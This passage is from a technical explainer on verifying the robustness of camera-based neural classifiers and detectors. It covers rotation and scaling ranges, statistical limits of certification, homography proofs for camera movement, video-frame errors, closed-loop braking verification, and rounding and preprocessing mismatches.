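Several causes of roll can act together. Suppose the mounting allows 0.5 degrees either way, vibration adds 0.3, the car leans by up to 3 degrees in bends and the road slopes by up to 2. The total is 5.8 degrees. Engineers often combine independent errors by adding their squares and taking the square root, which gives 3.7 degrees. But local transformational robustness has to hold for every setting in the range, so the smaller figure is justified only if the designers accept that the roll will sometimes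 exceed it.

An object's size in a picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so the range of distances determines the range of scalings a classifier must withstand. With the same camera, a sign 0.9 metres wide covers about 25 pixels at 60 metres, 50 at 30 metres and 100 at 15 metres. To cover that range from a picture taken at 30 metres, the classifier must withstand scale factors from 0.5 to 2. The scaling proofs that Super-DeepG and CGT produced for TinyImageNet pictures covered changes of up to 2%, which corresponds to moving from 30 metres to 29.4, a distance a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers in about 0.04 seconds. Enlarging a distant picture can't add the detail that a closer camera would record, so engineers need real pictures from several distances as starting points.

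The exposure error gives a range for contrast. Cameras commonly store a light level L as roughly L^(1/2.2), so twice the light multiplies pixel values by 2^(1/2.2), or about 1.37. If the exposure can be wrong by a factor of two either way, α runs from 0.73 to 1.37 with β at zero. At the upper end, every pixel that started above 0.73 clips to white.

Vibration also blurs the picture. A camera turning at 20 degrees per second turns 0.2 degrees during a 10-millisecond exposure, which smears a point in the centre over almost 6 pixels. A requirement that covered only displacement would leave out this blur.

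Such calculations include only the causes someone has thought of. A poster by Hu, Marsso and colleagues adds a step that collects possible scene changes from descriptions of operating situations and matches each to an image transformation. The human limits are still a useful check. If the calculated range includes pictures that people cannot recognise, or that should have a different label, a better classifier may not solve the problem, and the designers may need a firmer bracket, a better lens or narrower operating conditions.

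### Standards and regulators

Kouvaros and Lomuscio expected certification of autonomous systems to require formal proofs, and pointed to DO-333, an aviation standard on formal methods. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard, now describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving the robustness of neural networks, but its users still have to decide which changes their system should withstand.

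In its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the parameters of the conditions their system is designed for. For a camera system, these could include the ranges of angle, distance and light calculated above. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety assurance (2024) is more general and sets out principles and plans for future work.

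## What does passing these tests say about a camera system in use?

Failed tests support firmer conclusions about a camera system than passed ones. A proof of local transformational robustness covers only one picture, one kind of change and one mathematical model of the classifier. It takes several more steps to conclude that a camera system is reliable, and the evidence for most of them is weak. In video tests, classifiers often fail on frames nearly identical to ones they classify correctly, and the first methods for proving robustness to camera movement succeed on few realistic pictures.

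### From 100 pictures to the rest

Cohen and colleagues certified 98 of 100 MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. If those digits were a random sample, the share of all such digits that would pass is between about 93% and 99.8%, with 95% confidence (Clopper–Pearson interval).

Even if all 100 of 100 pictures pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.6%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one picture in 1,000 fails, a tester needs about 3,000 random pictures with no failures, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Super-DeepG could check 3,000 digits in 20 minutes. But a camera that takes 30 pictures per second takes 108,000 an hour, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 would still mean about 108 failures an hour.

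The interval applies only to pictures drawn in the same way as the sample. A random sample of daytime photographs gives no limit on the failure rate at night or with a dirty lens. Collecting many frames from one drive doesn't help much either, because consecutive frames show the same few objects. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 consecutive frames cover 100 seconds and carry far less information than 3,000 separate scenes.

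Each certificate also covers only one test picture, which the camera will never take again. A system could certify every new picture as it arrives instead of relying on a test sample, but Super-DeepG takes 7.6 seconds even for a small CIFAR-10 picture. Such a certificate would also show only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

### Stable answers can be wrong

A classifier that calls every picture a "3" would pass every test that only checks whether the label stays the same, so Cohen and colleagues start from pictures the classifier labels correctly. Testers can identify these pictures because test pictures come with the right labels, but a system in use has no right labels to check against.

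On CIFAR-10, the network classified 74 of 100 pictures correctly, and Super-DeepG proved that 65 of those answers (88%) stay the same at every angle. If the 26 wrong answers were equally stable, about 23 would also stay the same, and more than a quarter of all the provably stable answers would be wrong. The real proportion is probably lower, since wrong answers often have small margins, but stability alone doesn't show that an answer is right.

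A classifier can also output only labels from a fixed list. If a traffic-sign classifier receives a picture of a billboard, it will still label it as some traffic sign, and that label may be the same at every angle and in any light.

### When the camera itself moves

Rotating a picture reproduces what happens when a camera rolls about its line of sight. Other camera movements change the perspective, which no affine transformation can do. An affine transformation keeps parallel lines parallel, but the two edges of a road converge in a photograph. A homography, the transformation that relates two views of a flat surface, allows for this by adding a division:

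x′ = (h₁₁x + h₁₂y + h₁₃) / (h₃₁x + h₃₂y + h₃₃)

y′ = (h₂₁x + h₂₂y + h₂₃) / (h₃₁x + h₃₂y + h₃₃)

The denominator accounts for distance, so more distant parts of the surface appear smaller. If h₃₁ and h₃₂ are zero and h₃₃ is 1, the denominator is always 1 and the transformation is affine.

Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ. Heights in the new picture, measured from the horizontal line through its centre, change by the factor

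cos ψ − (x/f) · sin ψ,

where x is the distance to the right of the centre and f is the focal length, both in pixels. For the camera in the previous section, with a focal length of 1,663 pixels and a width of 1,920, a yaw of 5 degrees makes objects about 5% shorter at one edge and 5% taller at the other.

In May 2026, Durand and colleagues published the first formal proofs for such changes. They derived the homography for each of six camera movements, computed limits on the pixel values with the several-lines method of Batten and colleagues, and passed those limits to the solver VENUS. They tested 100 pictures from each of three datasets, including GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which VENUS proved that the network's label stays correct over the whole range.

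| Camera movement | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forwards | 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

VENUS ran out of time in 178 of the 600 traffic-sign cases, so up to 30% are undecided, and the zeros don't show that the networks failed on every sign. Verification took almost 90 minutes per picture on average. As with the affine proofs, some of the remaining counterexamples may be pictures that no camera movement would produce.

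Loose pixel limits probably lowered the other figures too. For yaw on MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10. Splitting the range into shorter intervals, as Super-DeepG does, might raise these figures, so the zero at 10 degrees may be partly due to the certification method.

Durand and colleagues suggest that roll and sideways movement did best because they are affine transformations, which are common in training. On MNIST, the distance the digit moves may matter more. The datasets don't specify a focal length, so the team chose one for each. They report that the yaw formula fails only at 72 degrees or more. If that applies to MNIST, the focal length is about 43 pixels (14 × tan 72°). A 5-degree yaw would then shift the digit by 3.8 pixels, while a 5-degree roll would move the midpoint of each side of the image by only 1.2. The yaw would also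 change the perspective, but this would alter heights at the edges of the image by only about 3%.

The method assumes a flat scene with nothing in front of it. This assumption isn't needed when the camera only turns on the spot, because the same homography then applies at every distance. When the camera moves to a new place, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and uncover what was behind them, which no homography can reproduce.

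Durand and colleagues describe sideways movement in these tests as a shear, which is how a picture of the ground changes. A traffic sign facing the camera would shift instead. The rows for sideways, forward and vertical movement are therefore more relevant to road markings and runways than to upright signs.

The type of padding affected the results for small angles. For CIFAR-10 and yaws of up to 2.5 degrees, 34% of images were certified with black padding and 42% with padding that mirrored the picture at its edge. At 5 degrees, the figures were 7% and 9%. Mirrored padding made no difference for traffic signs.

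The most practical test used a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue the approach. VENUS certified 16% of the test pictures for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. The network had no robustness training, and the uncertified pictures aren't necessarily failures. Even when a picture is certified, the certificate covers very little of a flight, since an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in 1.4 milliseconds.

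### Nearly identical video frames

Researchers can use video to test classifiers on changes that occur naturally. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos and collected up to ten frames before it and ten after, about a third of a second each way. Four experts removed frames in which the object, the background or the blur had changed noticeably. The researchers counted a classifier as correct on a video only if it was right on every remaining nearby frame.

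The table shows the results for the 1,109 videos with ImageNet's kinds of object. All the networks learned from ImageNet photographs first.

| Network and additional training | Chosen frame | Worst nearby frame |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| ResNet-50, random noise, blur or contrast changes | 68.8% | 53.2% |
| ResNeXt-101, harmful pixel noise | 54.3% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-50, video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% |
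| ResNet-152, video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% |

After training on video frames, ResNet-50 classified the chosen frame correctly in 80.8% of the videos. In at least 19% of those correct cases, it was wrong on a nearby frame that looked almost the same to people. Training on videos improved accuracy overall but barely changed the gap between accuracy on the chosen frame and accuracy on the most difficult nearby frame.

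The human check makes these figures more convincing than those from earlier video tests. Without it, fast movement could have hidden the object or changed the scene, which would have made the errors less surprising. Skipping the check would have increased the drop in accuracy by only one or two points.

Scoring a classifier by its worst result in about 20 frames is strict, however, because one wrong frame counts the same as getting them all wrong. A system that combines several frames could ignore a single error. Shankar and colleagues were concerned with systems that must respond quickly and so have little time to wait for more frames.

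Robustness to artificial changes predicted these results poorly. Training with random noise, blur or contrast changes didn't help substantially, and training against harmful pixel noise reduced the drop by about three points compared with networks of similar ordinary accuracy. Networks that did well on the chosen frames also tended to do well on the worst ones, so ordinary accuracy was a better predictor. The table includes no network trained specifically on rotations and shifts, so it doesn't show whether that training would help more.

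Robustness to rotation and shift covers only some of the changes that occur in a video. When a dog turns its head, its shape in the image changes, and the same frame may also contain motion blur and compression errors. A classifier could pass separate tests for rotation, blur and brightness and still fail on this frame.

### Finding objects as well as naming them

Many camera systems use object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. Shankar and colleagues found that nearby frames also disrupted detection. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when boxes are well placed and correctly labeled. The score of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell from 62.8 on the chosen frames to 48.8 on the worst nearby ones. When they ignored the labels and scored only the boxes, it fell almost as much, from 76.6 to 64.2.

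Proofs for detectors therefore need to cover the position of the box. *VerifIoU* (2024) does this for noise, brightness and contrast. It first computes limits on each coordinate of the predicted box, then turns these into limits on the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover.

The second step can lose precision in the same way as pixel limits do. Suppose the correct box measures 10 by 10 pixels and each edge of the predicted box may be off by one pixel. The overlap is lowest, at 64/100 = 0.64, when the predicted box is 8 by 8 and lies inside the correct one. Bounding each operation separately gives only 0.36, because it divides the smallest shared area, 64, by the largest total area the bounds allow, 180. If the requirement is an overlap of at least 0.5, the detector meets it but the proof fails. *VerifIoU*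 uses this method as its baseline.

The meaning of "verified" also varies between detection tests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a small version of YOLO, a popular detector, for 52-by-52-pixel images. The network proposes 845 boxes, and a case counts as verified if at least one of them still identifies the right object with enough confidence. In a verified case, the network can't miss the object, but it may also report objects that don't exist, which can be dangerous too if the system controls automatic braking.

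### Errors over time

In a vehicle, each camera picture influences the steering or braking, and so affects where the next picture is taken. Several wrong answers in a row can cause an accident, even though a single one may do no harm. If a car travels at 20 metres per second and decides 20 times a second whether to brake, each picture in which it misses an obstacle leaves it one metre less to brake in, so missing the obstacle in 20 successive pictures leaves it 20 metres less.

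To prove that the whole system is safe, a program computes every position and speed the vehicle could reach after each time step. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that this requires a mathematical model of every component, including the camera. Most methods replace the camera with a neural network that generates an image for each position.

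Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*) use the geometric transformations from the earlier proofs instead of a learned camera model. They divide the picture into objects and move each one separately. In one simulated task, the controller swings a two-segment arm. The upper segment rotates about a fixed point, while the lower one rotates and moves with the end of the upper one. DeepG computes limits on the pixels of each segment, and the program combines these limits into limits on the whole picture, the controller's action and the arm's next position.

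The method produced useful limits for several steps ahead on three simple simulated tasks, with pictures up to 100 by 100 pixels. The limits widened with every step because each step starts from the range computed in the one before. The program must know the system's physics and separate the scene into objects, as Estornell and colleagues acknowledge, and both are easier in a simulator than on a street.

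In the newest study, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) asked whether emergency braking would always stop a simulated car before a stationary obstacle. They divided all combinations of distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. A cell fails if the car can collide from any point in it, in any lighting and weather conditions the camera model allows.

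| Camera model | Safe | Failed | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier greyscale model | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| New colour model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

An earlier method had left 38% of the greyscale cells undecided. For the colour model, the program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

Most of the failures would happen even if the camera system made no errors. Full braking slows this car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so at speed v it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop, or 57 metres at top speed. In about 32% of all the combinations, the car is already too close to stop. A test of single labels would not distinguish perception errors that cause a collision from those that make no difference.

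The proofs apply to the model of the camera, and no proof connects that model to a real camera. The greyscale model, for which every cell is settled, scores only 0.449 for structural similarity to simulator pictures not used to train it, where 1 means identical. The colour model scores 0.823, but its pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels and also imitate a simulator.

Accuracy can also conflict with ease of proof. For the colour test, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original distance-estimating network with a smaller convolutional one. In ten GPU-hours, their program verified 120 cells with the smaller network and 10 with one of the original size. But the smaller network's average error was 38 centimetres, and the larger one's was 17.

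### The program that actually runs

Even a correct proof about a network may not apply to the software that runs it. Because of rounding, the order of additions can affect the result. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Graphics cards perform many additions in parallel, and the order of those additions can vary between machines or between runs.

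Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their labels only in a chosen computing environment. None of the verifiers they tested detected this hidden behaviour. Such an attack requires someone to tamper with the network and to know where it will run. In an ordinary network, rounding should change the label only when the top classes have nearly equal scores.

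Preparing the picture can cause larger differences. Before classification, software decodes the image file and resizes the picture, and the libraries used in training often do this differently from those in the finished product. *SysNoise* (2023) measures the effect on more than 20 networks. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with four resizing methods. One version was trained with a single method, and the other with randomly chosen methods.

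| Resizing method in use | Trained with Pillow bilinear | Trained with mixed methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bilinear | 76.6% | 76.2% |
| OpenCV, bilinear | 75.3% | 76.4% |
| Pillow, nearest pixel | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| OpenCV, nearest pixel | 72.1% | 75.8% |

Pillow and OpenCV, two common image libraries, both have a resizing method called bilinear, but switching from one to the other lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The share of images whose predicted label changed must be at least that large, and could be larger because some wrong answers may have become right. When several differences between training and use occurred together, ResNet-50 lost about 4 points of accuracy and the detector Faster R-CNN lost 10.7 points of mean average precision.

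A robustness proof usually starts from the pixel values of a picture that one program has decoded and resized. If the product uses a different program, the network receives different pixel values, which may lie outside the proved range. Engineers can avoid this by using the product's own software to prepare the pictures for the proof. Training on pictures decoded and resized by a mix of methods also helps and reduces accuracy only slightly, as the table shows.

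### What each kind of test can find

Pixel-noise tests cover several problems that transformation tests miss. One is random sensor noise, which rotations and lighting changes don't reproduce. Another is small differences between image decoders. If the pixel values from two decoders never differ by more than 2 out of 255, a proof of robustness for ε = 2/255 covers both. Pixel-noise tests are also appropriate when an attacker can alter individual pixels but must keep the changes too small to notice.

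Sensor noise has no strict limit, although Cohen and colleagues describe white noise as an L-infinity ball. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one step out of 255, a limit of 8/255 is eight standard deviations, and practically no colour value will exceed it. With a standard deviation of two steps, about ten of the 150,528 colour values in a typical ImageNet picture will exceed the limit, so the proof no longer covers the picture. The classifier may still be right, because random noise is rarely as harmful as the worst noise an attacker could choose.

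An attacker may also have easier options than small pixel changes. Someone who can replace the whole picture has no reason to keep the changes within ε, and a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount. A proof of robustness to pixel noise rules out one kind of attack, so it is useful only if that kind of attack is possible.

Transformation tests are most useful when they find a failure. If a classifier misreads a sign after a 2-degree rotation, and the camera's mounting allows 2 degrees of roll, the engineers have found a problem without assuming anything about other pictures. They also don't need a proof to find such cases. In the braking experiments, Akinwande and colleagues found most failures by trying random starting points and conditions, the part of their method that took the least computation.

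If a classifier misreads a digitally rotated picture of a sign, padding or interpolation may have caused the error. To check, engineers can tilt the actual camera by the same angle and photograph the same sign. If the system misreads that picture too, the fault is real, and they can retrain the classifier or tighten the mounting. One failure doesn't show how common such errors are, so they also need to repeat the test on a random sample of scenes from the places where the system will be used.
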